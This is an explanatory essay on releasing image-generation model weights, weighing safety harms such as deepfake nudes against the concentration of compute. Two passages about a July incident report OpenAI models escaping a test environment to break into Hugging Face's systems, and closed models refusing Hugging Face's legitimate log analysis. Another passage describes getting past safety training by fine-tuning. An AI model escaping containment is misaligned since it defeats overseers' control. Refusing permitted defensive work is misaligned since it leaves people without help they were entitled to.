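# Open release of image-generation models: its effects on safety and on the concentration of compute

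## What is released when an image model is released

An image-generation model is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and let people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. This is called a hosted model. Others release an open-weight model, which means they publish its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download them, run the model on their own machine and change it. Open release means publishing the weights, whatever the licence and even if the training data stay secret.

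People have argued over the open release of image models since August 2022, when the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Critics point to the sexual images of real people, including children, that users have since made with open models. Supporters answer that if nobody can download the weights, a few firms with large stocks of computer chips will decide what everyone else may make. Both arguments depend on what a developer releases when it publishes a model.

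### How a diffusion model works

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) developed its design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

Training takes a very large collection of captioned pictures. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, used roughly 860 million of them for Imagen, a Google model. In Stable Diffusion, a helper network first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, a latent. By the figures in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the data sheet that the model's academic developers wrote, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The training program then picks a noise level t at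 random, mixes that much noise into the latent, and feeds the result to a second network together with a numerical encoding of the caption. This denoising network guesses what noise went in. The program measures the error and nudges the network's numbers in whatever direction makes it smaller. The quantity to minimise is the average of

‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, zₜ the noisy latent, y the caption and ε̂ the network's guess. The earliest published version of Stable Diffusion went through 431,000 such adjustments, each on a batch of 2,048 pictures.

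To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, runs the denoising network, removes part of the noise the network identifies, and repeats. CompVis used 50 rounds in its tests. A decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

The prompt gets most of its grip from a trick named classifier-free guidance. During training the developers blank out about one caption in ten, so the network also learns to denoise with no text at all. During generation the program makes both guesses at every step and combines them:

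guess = w × (guess with the prompt) + (1 − w) × (guess without it)

When w is above 1, the result moves past the prompted guess, away from the unprompted one. Saharia and colleagues found that a larger w makes pictures match the text more closely but also makes them harsh and oversaturated, unless a correction they devised is applied.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they fit in an ordinary file. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) puts the 2022 model at about 4.2 gigabytes. A current model, described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), has 5.6 billion weights in its image generator, which take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. Each training picture contributes "a few tweaks to some numeric weights" (Willison, 2022) rather than being stored in the file, though CompVis observed that the 2022 model had partly memorised images that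 occurred many times in the data.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful output. It can be applied to the training data, the weights, the accompanying software, or the service through which people use the model.

Filtering the training data is the earliest safeguard. OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures before training its DALL·E 2 model, according to the company's *DALL·E 2*. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs explains that it filters out several kinds of nude and pornographic material and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Stable Diffusion's developers left in a good deal of adult material. They warn in the model card that the training set contains it and that the model is not fit for use in products "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations".

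After the main training, a developer can also train the model further to suppress particular concepts. Black Forest Labs says this step cut successful attempts to obtain CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII, sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent) from its FLUX.2 models by 77 to 98 percent. The figures come from trials by Cinder, a testing firm the company hired. The trials covered prompts and uploaded pictures, but did not measure what happens when someone retrains the model to undo the suppression.

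The accompanying software is separate from the weights, although the two usually come together. The download page for the 2022 release, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, lists the text encoder, the denoising network, the decoder and a "safety checker" in separate folders. The checker examines pictures after they are generated and blocks those it classes as unsafe, but a user can switch it off.

A service gives the developer the most control over how a model is used, because every request passes through the developer's machines. OpenAI refused prompts and uploads that its filters caught, watched for patterns of misuse and closed accounts. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that users had made more than 3 million images by May 2022. OpenAI's systems had flagged under 0.05 percent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed a violation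 in about 30 percent of the flagged cases. The violation figures cover only what the systems caught, among users whom OpenAI had picked for the preview.

Once the weights are public, the developer fully controls only its own service, if it runs one. Every copy keeps the effects of data filtering and concept suppression, including any flaws, which the developer can no longer repair there. It can publish an improved version, but the old one still works. Each user can turn off the software filter. The developer can still use persuasion and law, by forbidding misuse in its licence and sending takedown requests to websites that break it. Black Forest Labs does both, and concedes that after release "it is not possible to fully withdraw all copies" of a model with a newly found flaw.

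### Changing a model after release

People who hold the weights can also train them further. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on new examples, for instance so that it draws in a certain style or handles a subject it used to get wrong. Full fine-tuning changes the whole set of weights and produces another file of several gigabytes. Training an adapter, most often a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a much smaller set of numbers, which the software adds to the originals when the model runs. One person can publish an adapter for a watercolour style, and anyone with the same base model can load it. Users of a hosted model can do none of this unless the developer offers it as a service.

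Personalisation is fine-tuning that teaches a model one particular face, pet or product. When Stable Diffusion came out, this still seemed to take a lot of images. In a column carried by the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson imagined someone retraining the model on a large cache of photographs of Donald Trump to depict him more accurately. DreamBooth, a method released in September 2022, needed only three to five pictures (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*). This made it possible to personalise a model on private individuals as well as celebrities, and made the method useful both to a shopkeeper with a few product shots and to an abuser with a few photographs from social media.

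Adapters spread through model-hosting platforms, chiefly Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models, and Civitai, a site devoted to generated images and the models that make them. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's own count of 446,000 adapters trained on the site in 2024. They also describe a loop in which a developer publishes a model, others download it, modify it and upload the result, and still others build on that or put it in an app. After a few rounds, the person typing the prompt may never have dealt with the original developer or read its licence.

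### Compute for training, fine-tuning and running

Compute is processing power. A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. GPU-hours are easier to convert into a cost, but FLOP are better for comparing runs from different years because a new chip does far more operations per hour than an old one.

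Training an image model from scratch takes far more computing power than fine-tuning one. CompVis reported that the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU-hours on 256 data-centre chips, or about 24 days of continuous work. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and often needs only a few examples. Civitai's 446,000 fine-tuned adapters in one year suggest how much less computing power this takes, since very few of the people who made them could have had a data centre.

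Running a model once takes the least compute. Rombach and colleagues moved the noise-removal work from pixels to latents partly to reduce the compute needed, so Stable Diffusion ran on home graphics cards from the start. FLUX 3 Image Klein takes under nine seconds per picture on an Nvidia RTX 4070, a gaming PC card, which is about 400 pictures per GPU-hour.

Generating one image takes little compute, but the total can be large. Users make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). If each image took one second on one chip, a guess for illustration only, the total would be 1.1 million GPU-hours a week, about seven times what it took to train the first Stable Diffusion. A popular hosted model therefore keeps using its developer's chips long after training ends, while users of an open model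 can run it on their own.

### The releases of 2022

OpenAI widened access to DALL·E 2 in stages between April and September 2022. In April it showed the model to a small group of trusted users and kept the weights to itself. In May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. In July it began inviting a million more and selling extra prompts at $15 for 115, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). It dropped the waiting list in September. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that more than 1.5 million users were by then making over 2 million images a day.

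Google was more cautious with Imagen, which Saharia and colleagues presented in May. They reported that human judges preferred it to DALL·E 2, but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. They cited the risk of harassment and misinformation, and an audit that had found pornography and racist slurs in one of the model's data sources. They hoped to find a way to share the model that would balance "the value of external auditing with the risks of unrestricted open-access".

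Stability AI and its academic partners planned to release much more than either company, though still in stages. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers who asked for access, with a public release to follow. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported just over a thousand recipients in mid-August. The weights then appeared on the message board 4chan, where users soon made pornographic pictures of celebrities. The AI Incident Database lists this as *Incident 314*, dated 17 August. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters (2022).

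Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a licence that allowed commercial use and made users legally and ethically responsible for how they used the model, along with a safety classifier that was on by default. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of video memory. According to Willison, within a week people had built a graphical interface, started a Photoshop plug-in and got the model working on Apple laptops.

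The leak probably brought the release forward by only a few days, since Stability AI meant to publish anyway. It matters more because it shows how gated access to weights can fail. OpenAI could admit a thousand people a week and still shut any of them out later, but once Stability AI had sent out a thousand copies, a single recipient was enough to end the restriction for everybody.

### Image models in late 2026

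Both kinds of release are thriving four years on, and some developers practise both. Black Forest Labs (2026), whose chief executive, Robin Rombach, co-wrote the 2021 paper, announced its FLUX 3 family in July. In the previous generation, it kept the strongest version, FLUX.2 pro, on its own and its partners' servers but published the weights of another, FLUX.2 dev (The Decoder, *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature*). Ideogram published the weights of version 4.0 in June 2026 (The Decoder, *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*), but by October Black Forest Labs was listing Ideogram's version 4.5 among closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* covers Alibaba's newest open model, and Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) covers OpenAI's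 two newest hosted models.

| Model | Developer | Access | Weights in the image generator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Black Forest Labs | open-weight | 5.6 billion | Black Forest Labs |
| Qwen Image 2.1 | Alibaba | open-weight; commercial resale needs a separate licence | 7 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Krea 2 | Krea | open-weight | 12.9 billion | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX.2 dev | Black Forest Labs | open-weight; commercial use needs a licence | 32 billion | The Decoder |
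| Ideogram 4.0 | Ideogram | open-weight; commercial use needs a paid licence | not stated | The Decoder |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst | OpenAI | hosted | not stated | Mediasat |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | Google | hosted | not stated | Tom's Hardware |
| Muse Image | Meta | hosted | not stated | Tom's Hardware |
| Midjourney v8 | Midjourney | hosted | not stated | The Decoder |

The best hosted models still make better pictures than the openly released ones. On AI Arena, a public leaderboard, Tom's Hardware found Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 at 1,228 points, Google's Nano Banana 2 at 1,260, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, since replaced, at 1,423. If the points work like chess ratings, as they do on most such leaderboards, viewers would prefer OpenAI's pictures to Alibaba's about three times in four, and Google's to Alibaba's slightly more than half the time. Black Forest Labs reports that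 FLUX 3 Image Klein beats Qwen Image 2.1, but this is based on its internal evaluation.

### Two separate questions

Publishing an image model's file could make people safer or less safe. It could also weaken or strengthen a few large developers' control over computing power. These two questions are easy to confuse because the same act raises both.

The safety question is what people do with copies that no service supervises, and how much of that they could have done with other tools. The compute question is who owns the chips and who has to rent them. Publishing weights gives people the trained model but not the machines that trained it, so open image models could have caused a great deal of abuse without changing who owns the data centres. They could also have freed millions of people from dependence on OpenAI or Google for their pictures while letting students make nudes of their classmates.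 Reducing dependence on large data centres may even make abuse harder to prevent, because a model small enough to run on a home graphics card runs where no developer can refuse a prompt or close an account.

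## The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that outsiders who have a model's weights can find and repair faults that its developer missed or kept quiet about. They also argue that a handful of firms should not own a technology on which so many people will depend. They think the law should address the abuse that open models make possible by punishing the abusers rather than restricting the models.

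### Inspecting and repairing a model

Anyone who has an image model's weights can run one fixed version as often as they like, read the network's activations at every denoising step, and change some of them to see how the picture changes. If a hosted service draws every surgeon as a man, its users see only the prompts and pictures, so they cannot tell whether the cause is the training data, the weights or other software in the service. The developer may also replace the model before anyone finds out.

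Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, made this argument in a letter to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. In the paper attached to the letter, Stability AI (2023) argued that researchers and public authorities can audit an open model themselves, whereas with a closed one "risk management may depend on trust in the developer". In its response to a US government consultation, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the company added that outsiders can also correct an open model because fine-tuning needs so little compute. A small firm that finds a model misrepresenting its community can train it on better examples and publish the result.

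More than two hundred technology companies made a similar case in an open letter of 24 July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If a few such models serve everybody, a single hidden fault can affect all their users. A hosted model is easier to repair than a released one, so the argument is strongest for faults that the developer does not know about or does not want to fix.

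The signatories also want defenders to have tools as good as the attackers'. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes an example from the same month, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but they refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. This was a hacking incident, and the nearest equivalent for images is building detectors for fakes.

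### Research on open image models

Researchers have used Stable Diffusion to test whether image models memorise their training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes generating pictures with Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and selecting those that scored highly on tests for memorisation. This recovered over a hundred near-identical copies of training images, including photographs of identifiable people and company logos. The researchers also trained hundreds of diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard research set of tiny pictures, to see what makes copying worse. Diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs, an older type of image generator.

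Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, got comparable results with far fewer runs of the network, and published the code and prompts so that others could check them. Webster also identified a kind of copy that is harder to detect, which reproduces most of a training picture but differs in some regions. These copies appeared even in newer systems whose developers had removed duplicate pictures from the training data, an obvious remedy for memorisation.

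Neither study depended wholly on open weights. Google had not published Imagen, so the first team must have had access that most outsiders lacked. Webster also extracted training images from Midjourney v4, a hosted model, which shows that outsiders can detect copying in a closed model. Finding out why a model copies is much harder without the weights. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces the copying to the numerical encoding of the prompt. Earlier papers that it cites disagree over whether particular neurons are responsible, which researchers could not settle just by prompting a hosted model.

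People who build detectors also need open models, because a detector trained on one generator's pictures often misses another's. For *Community Forensics* (2024), researchers downloaded thousands of image models from Hugging Face, added pictures from hand-picked open models and from commercial ones, and trained detectors on different numbers of generators. Detectors trained on more generators coped better with unfamiliar pictures. The researchers also say that the thousands of open models online make detection harder, so open release contributed to the problem as well as to the training data.

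The weights are useful in other safety work too. An auditor can measure bias in a hosted model by counting who appears in its pictures, but needs the weights to test a correction. Engineers can build an invisible watermark into an open model's decoder and then try to remove it, to learn how much tampering it survives. Stability AI's open software libraries include watermarking modules by default, although users can leave them out. Tools that protect artists make slight changes to a painting so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style, and their designers need a real model to work out which changes work. Chinmay Hegde, an associate professor at New York University, warned in NYU's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’* that without access to open models, people would put fewer resources into problems such as copyright and bias.

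### Withholding what others can build

EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers, made a fuller version of the safety argument in 2021. Its members wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI offered only as a service. In *Why Release a Large Language Model*, they argued that some safety research is impossible without a model's weights, above all interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network do. Some behaviours also appear only in large models. Since GPT-3 had been in use without catastrophe, they thought it better to study models of that size right away than to wait for dangerous ones.

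EleutherAI also thought that secrecy was futile. It estimated that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model by scaling up a known design. OpenAI had put its own lead over imitators at about six months at best. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1 percent of bad actors to cause over 99 percent of the harm and to be able to get a model for themselves, so withholding the weights would mostly stop people who wanted to study them.

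These percentages are guesses, and the reasoning fits images less well than text. A schoolboy who wants a fake nude of a classmate cannot afford to train an image model, so he can make the picture at home only because someone else has published the weights. If thousands of people with little money or skill do most of the harm, withholding a model could prevent a lot of it. The research argument applies to images much better, as the work on memorisation shows.

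EleutherAI argued for publishing a model similar to ones that already existed. It said it would withhold a model of unprecedented size because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of".

### Who decides what people can make

Mostaque's reasons in 2022 and 2023 had more to do with control than with research. Shortly before the release of Stable Diffusion, he told TechCrunch that only the company's 75 employees had voting rights and that no billionaires, big funds or governments controlled it (quoted in The Decoder, *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*). That October he called the model "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression", as long as it was not controlled by a few technology giants inclined to censor, according to the episode notes for Hard Fork's *Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?* (2022).

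Emad Mostaque's best example was Ukraine, where OpenAI did not offer its services. He told Smith (2023), in *OpenAI's actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI's Emad Mostaque*, that if OpenAI were the only provider of image models, a whole country under attack would have no such tools. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made it difficult or impossible to offer access consistently with its mission, and that it was working to reach more places. The objection still stands, because the decision lay with one company.

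He gave a fuller account the next month in a podcast interview, No Priors' *How can we make sure that everyone has access to AI?* (2023). He said private companies had drawn researchers away from universities, where a laboratory might have only a couple of GPUs, and that these companies would build products for business customers but not a model for Japan or India. He thought of trained models as infrastructure, like a 5G network, which governments should help pay for and everyone should be able to use. In *FLUX.2* (2025), Black Forest Labs similarly wrote that people everywhere should shape image models, "not just a few".

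Open models make businesses and public bodies less dependent on suppliers. In 2023, Stability AI gave the example of a bank that could fine-tune an open model on its own records without sending them to a supplier. A supplier also could not raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. The user still has to own or rent suitable chips.

Stability AI raised $101 million in October 2022 from investors including Lightspeed and Coatue, and Mostaque told Smith that they put no commercial pressure on the company. He resigned in March 2024, saying in Stability AI's notice that it was "now time to ensure AI remains open and decentralised". Computing's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque resigns, advocates for decentralised governance in AI* reports that he added on X that nobody would beat centralised AI "with more centralized AI". He also had other reasons to leave. *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is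 out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports quarrels with investors and an exodus of staff. Anyone who had downloaded Stable Diffusion still had it after he left, which is the sort of independence he had promised.

### The letter of 24 July 2026

By 2026 the case for open weights had much richer backers. A week before their July letter, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight language model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that policymakers in Washington began to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI. In the letter, the backers urged policymakers to promote open models instead.

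The first version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories, including Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. EleutherAI is also on the longer list, which has 235 signatories according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Stability AI and Anthropic are not on the list, and Anthropic published its own reply.

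The signatories argue that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training it themselves, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which helps smaller developers catch up. They ask the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

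Many of the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells chips, and Shepard notes that wider use of open models could increase its sales. OpenAI and Google, which keep most of their models closed, could sign without giving anything up, because the letter does not commit anyone to publishing weights. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that the argument is right, though none of this makes it wrong.

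### From free weights to a slower frontier

In a more ambitious version of the power argument, free weights give users a choice of supplier and also reduce the largest developers' revenue. Those developers would then buy fewer chips, so the most advanced models would improve more slowly and more firms would be able to build them. This outcome depends on several steps, and the supporters quoted here assert only some of them.

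Free weights attract more suppliers, because once a model is public, anyone with chips can sell access to it and anyone with suitable training examples can offer a specialised version. By February 2024, Stability AI had counted 2,036 variants of its SDXL image model on Hugging Face, from 1,417 outside developers. The NTIA, the US agency that ran the consultation, also thought open weights could promote competition, but in downstream markets, where smaller firms adapt models that large developers have already trained.

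More suppliers should mean lower prices. Firms that sell the same model can compete only on price and service, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. At an illustrative rental price of 40 cents an hour for a gaming card, each picture from FLUX 3 Image Klein would cost a firm about a tenth of a cent. The July signatories write that competition "drives down costs".

Lower prices should then reduce the dominant firms' earnings. Mostaque made this argument in the No Priors interview, saying he had expected the big companies to keep their models closed for four or five years, until one of them released its model and caused a "collapse" of the market. A company can afford to give away what its rivals sell if it earns its money from something else. Stability AI planned to charge for a hosted service and for custom models built for governments and large companies. Axios, writing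 about the July letter, likewise suggests that a win for open models could make AI more of a commodity and reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Lower earnings should in turn mean fewer chips, because developers pay for chips out of revenue or with money from investors who expect revenue later. If revenue and investment both shrink, the next training run should be smaller or come later. This argument is plausible, but neither Mostaque nor the July signatories made it. Mostaque expected to beat the large firms with computing power from elsewhere, and claimed that national supercomputers gave Stability AI access to more computing power than Microsoft or Google had. The signatories say that open weights create competition among makers of chips as well as models. But they also ask the government to help start-ups get compute, which suggests that they do not expect open weights alone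 to spread it more widely.

They want a "plural" frontier with more developers in it, not a slower one, and they want the United States to keep its lead. Mostaque did favour caution with the most powerful systems. He had signed an open letter calling for it in March 2023, and told No Priors that developers should have to register any model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP. But he was relying on regulation, rather than a fall in income, to restrain those developers.

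Lower earnings for developers also might not mean fewer chips. Cheap models may attract so many new users that total demand for computing power rises, which is why Nvidia has reason to like them. Developers' profits might fall while the companies that own data centres grew, and compute would then be no less concentrated.

### Punishing the act

Supporters acknowledge that people misuse open image models. Mostaque said in 2022 that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity". Stability AI gave a more careful answer in its 2024 comments, arguing that laws against fraud, defamation, election interference and NCII apply whatever tool a person uses, and that legislators should strengthen them where AI makes an offence new or more common. It added that Photoshop, Word and WhatsApp have all helped to spread deepfakes, fake news or phishing, and that governments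 do not regulate the technology inside them. EleutherAI had made the same comparison when it called language models "Photoshop for text".

The company wants users who misuse models to be punished. It also wants social networks to check for watermarks before they promote an image, in addition to the safeguards that developers and hosting firms can apply. For the most serious dangers, it wants governments to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. It argues that they should restrict a model only if the harm that remains after accounting for safeguards and existing law outweighs the loss of competition and scrutiny.

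The comparison with Photoshop is weakest on effort. Faking a convincing nude in Photoshop took skill and time, whereas a personalised model requires much less of both. Punishment also depends on finding the culprit, and a picture made on a home computer leaves no record with the developer. Stability AI accepted that open models "pose unique challenges" for preventing misuse, and in 2023 it told the Senate that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards". It thus accepted that some tools are too dangerous to leave to the criminal law alone, but did not include its own image models among them.

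## The case against open release

Opponents of open release think that punishing abusers comes too late. By the time a court hears of a fake nude, the picture has spread and the model that made it is still on thousands of computers. They want developers to prevent more of the harm in advance, which is possible only while the developer alone holds the weights. Three MIT researchers, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, made this case about image models in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in autumn 2022, soon after Stable Diffusion was released. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the same case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) about the more powerful general-purpose models they expected to follow.

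### No way back

Seger and colleagues write that "there is no 'undo' function" after an open release. The developer can offer an improved model, but people have to choose to switch. Users of ordinary software have good reason to update, since a security patch protects whoever installs it, but a safety update to an AI model often removes something the user could do before. Someone who wants to make nude art therefore has a reason to keep the old version, and so does someone who wants to make fake nudes of a classmate.

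Open release also prevents the developer from seeing how people use the model. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the pictures a customer uploads and refuse a set showing one private person. When someone does the same training on a home computer, the developer cannot check the pictures, and the victim may learn of it only when the generated images reach her school or employer.

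A safeguard is easier to remove from the accompanying software than from the model's weights. Users can switch off a software filter, but restoring an ability that the developer suppressed in the weights takes suitable examples, some compute and, by Seger and colleagues' estimate, about as much knowledge as a graduate course in machine learning provides. Only one person has to do it, though, since everyone else can download the result. In 2023, Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent this.

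One company's release can also weaken another company's safeguards. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who used the weights of open language models to find a method of bypassing the models' safety training. The method also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### From a rare skill to a common one

People made fake nudes long before Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, but Casper and colleagues argue that the older methods all required many pictures of the victim, a lot of time or real skill. Stable Diffusion and the tools built around it required little of any of these. A user could personalise the model on a few photographs, or repaint part of a real photograph, through a graphical interface without writing code.

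Critics of open release describe the harm a single fake can do. After a journalist was depicted in a fake sex video, she received death threats, and someone published her home address beside advertisements offering her for sex. She stopped writing for months. Police have told some victims of such fakes to "go offline".

The argument about skill depends on how many people would make such pictures but don't know how. Suppose a thousand people in a city would make them if it were easy, but only ten have the skill. An easy tool could then multiply the number of fakes by a hundred without making anyone more malicious. If nearly everyone who wanted a fake could already make one, the tool would change much less.

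### What a delay is worth

Casper and colleagues concede that AI generators of offensive content "were probably always inevitable", but add "not this soon". A delay gives lawmakers and safety researchers a better chance of keeping up.

Lawmakers could have used the time to strengthen protections against deepfake intimate images. In 2022 only a few US states had made it a crime to disclose them. Casper and colleagues supported proposals by Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, to let victims sue without revealing their names and to let courts order platforms to remove the pictures. Such laws would have helped more people if legislatures had passed them before the tools spread.

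Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, makes a similar point about AI in general in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a system he compares to a country of geniuses.

In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best closed language models were about six months ahead of the best open ones. If closed developers learned to control their own systems, they could use that lead to warn everyone else and prepare defences. A shorter lead would leave them less time to do so.

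Alexander is neutral on open weights and does not want safety advocates to use their influence to push for a ban. He expects governments to ignore the danger of AI-assisted hacking until the first serious damage and then to ban open weights in a panic, which he thinks will be soon enough. But released weights cannot be recalled, so a ban at that point would stop new releases and leave every downloaded copy working. Delaying a release avoids this problem but also makes everyone with a legitimate use wait.

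### From DALL·E 2 to Stable Diffusion

Casper and colleagues built their essay around one case, in which OpenAI's precautions with DALL·E 2 failed because another company released a similar model. They count ten precautions. OpenAI removed offensive material from the training data, tested the model itself and had an independent team look for problems. It kept the weights and architecture private. Users had to sign up and explain why they wanted access, and at first they had to wait for it. OpenAI filtered their prompts and the resulting images, suspended people who entered too many suspicious prompts, and kept updating the system as problems appeared.

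These measures seemed to work. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive content out of DALL·E 2, and they had seen posts by Reddit users who tried to make pornography with it but failed, and often lost their accounts.

But OpenAI had also published a paper in April 2022 that showed what DALL·E 2 could do and described much of the method. Casper and colleagues say this made it easier for others to fund and build copies. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion less than five months later and confirmed that DALL·E 2 had been a main inspiration. OpenAI's long report on the risks hardly mentioned copying, although other developers had already imitated its language model GPT-3.

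The essay probably overstates how much Stable Diffusion owed to OpenAI. OpenAI's success may well have made it easier to raise money and given Stability AI a reason to hurry, but Rombach and his co-authors had published Stable Diffusion's basic design in 2021, before the DALL·E 2 paper appeared.

Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI, Stability AI, other developers of similar models and Hugging Face jointly responsible for the harm. They think a company should answer "for all of the foreseeable consequences of the systems they release", which would include copies made by others. They criticise Stability AI most for its safeguards, because its optional image filter worked poorly. They call Hugging Face a repeat offender because it had earlier hosted GPT-4chan, a language model that produced hate speech.

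They propose three principles for future systems:

- **Scope of function.** A developer should build a model for a limited purpose, for instance by training it on narrower data, and make sure that others cannot easily fine-tune it for something more harmful.
- **Limits on access.** A developer should restrict what people can do with the model and, for the most capable systems, who can use it at all. Publishing the training details can undo every other restriction, because it lets others build their own version.
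- **A full account of costs and benefits.** A developer should set out all the likely harms and benefits and explain why the benefits are greater. Casper and colleagues think that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion fail this test, because they saw no fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment.

An open image model could hardly meet the first principle, because personalisation exists to make a model do things its developer never planned.

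Casper and colleagues also worry about what the case means for more powerful systems, such as video generators and AI agents. They argue that a regulator should concentrate on the companies that first develop a capability, because these companies are fewer and have more money. They suggest the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which made Google accept regular privacy audits after its Buzz social network exposed Gmail users' contacts in 2010. The FTC could act in that case because Google had broken promises to its users. Image developers promise very little about what their models will produce, and the agency usually acts only after the harm, so Casper and colleagues want basic safety duties that apply before release.

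### Objections from readers

One commenter compared the essay's verdict on entertainment to someone in the 1910s rejecting film because it might spread propaganda. Casper and colleagues replied that film also had obvious uses in education and communication, and asked what the equivalents were for image models. Another commenter suggested illustrated slides and scientific papers. Casper and colleagues liked the idea but said that a model trained on a much smaller set of pictures could make these with less risk.

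Other readers stressed access to creative tools. Many amateur artists use free alternatives to Photoshop because they cannot afford it or want to adapt their software, and open image models serve them in the same way. The essay dismissed this point too quickly. People now make billions of pictures every week, which shows that they value image generation. But most of that evidence comes from hosted services, so it is a weaker sign that they need the weights.

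Several objectors argued that older tools could already produce fakes. One, who had used Stable Diffusion for a week, found that realistic fakes took so long to make that Photoshop was probably easier. Another pointed out that a single photograph and an image editor had always been enough. Casper and colleagues answered that they were less worried about the basic program than about personalisation, easier interfaces and future improvements. They were right about the direction of development. Users have since posted hundreds of thousands of adapters on Civitai alone, though that count includes harmless styles as well as faces.

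A commenter also wanted the law to regulate uses rather than tools, arguing that society permits research on gene editing but regulates its applications, and that lawmakers could treat deepfake pornography the same way. Casper and colleagues did not want a government ban on image models, and one of them said limits on use would be acceptable. But he thought that nobody yet had good technical means of enforcing such limits, and that developers should hold back more powerful models until such means existed.

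The last objection was that if OpenAI had not built DALL·E 2, somebody else would have. Casper and colleagues replied that this would have happened later. The 2021 paper is evidence against their reply, because other researchers were already close to building a similar model.

### More capable models, and ways to share them

Seger and colleagues think open release had done more good than harm up to 2023, and they do not say that any model available then was too dangerous to publish. They worry about "highly capable" models, which match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks and might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

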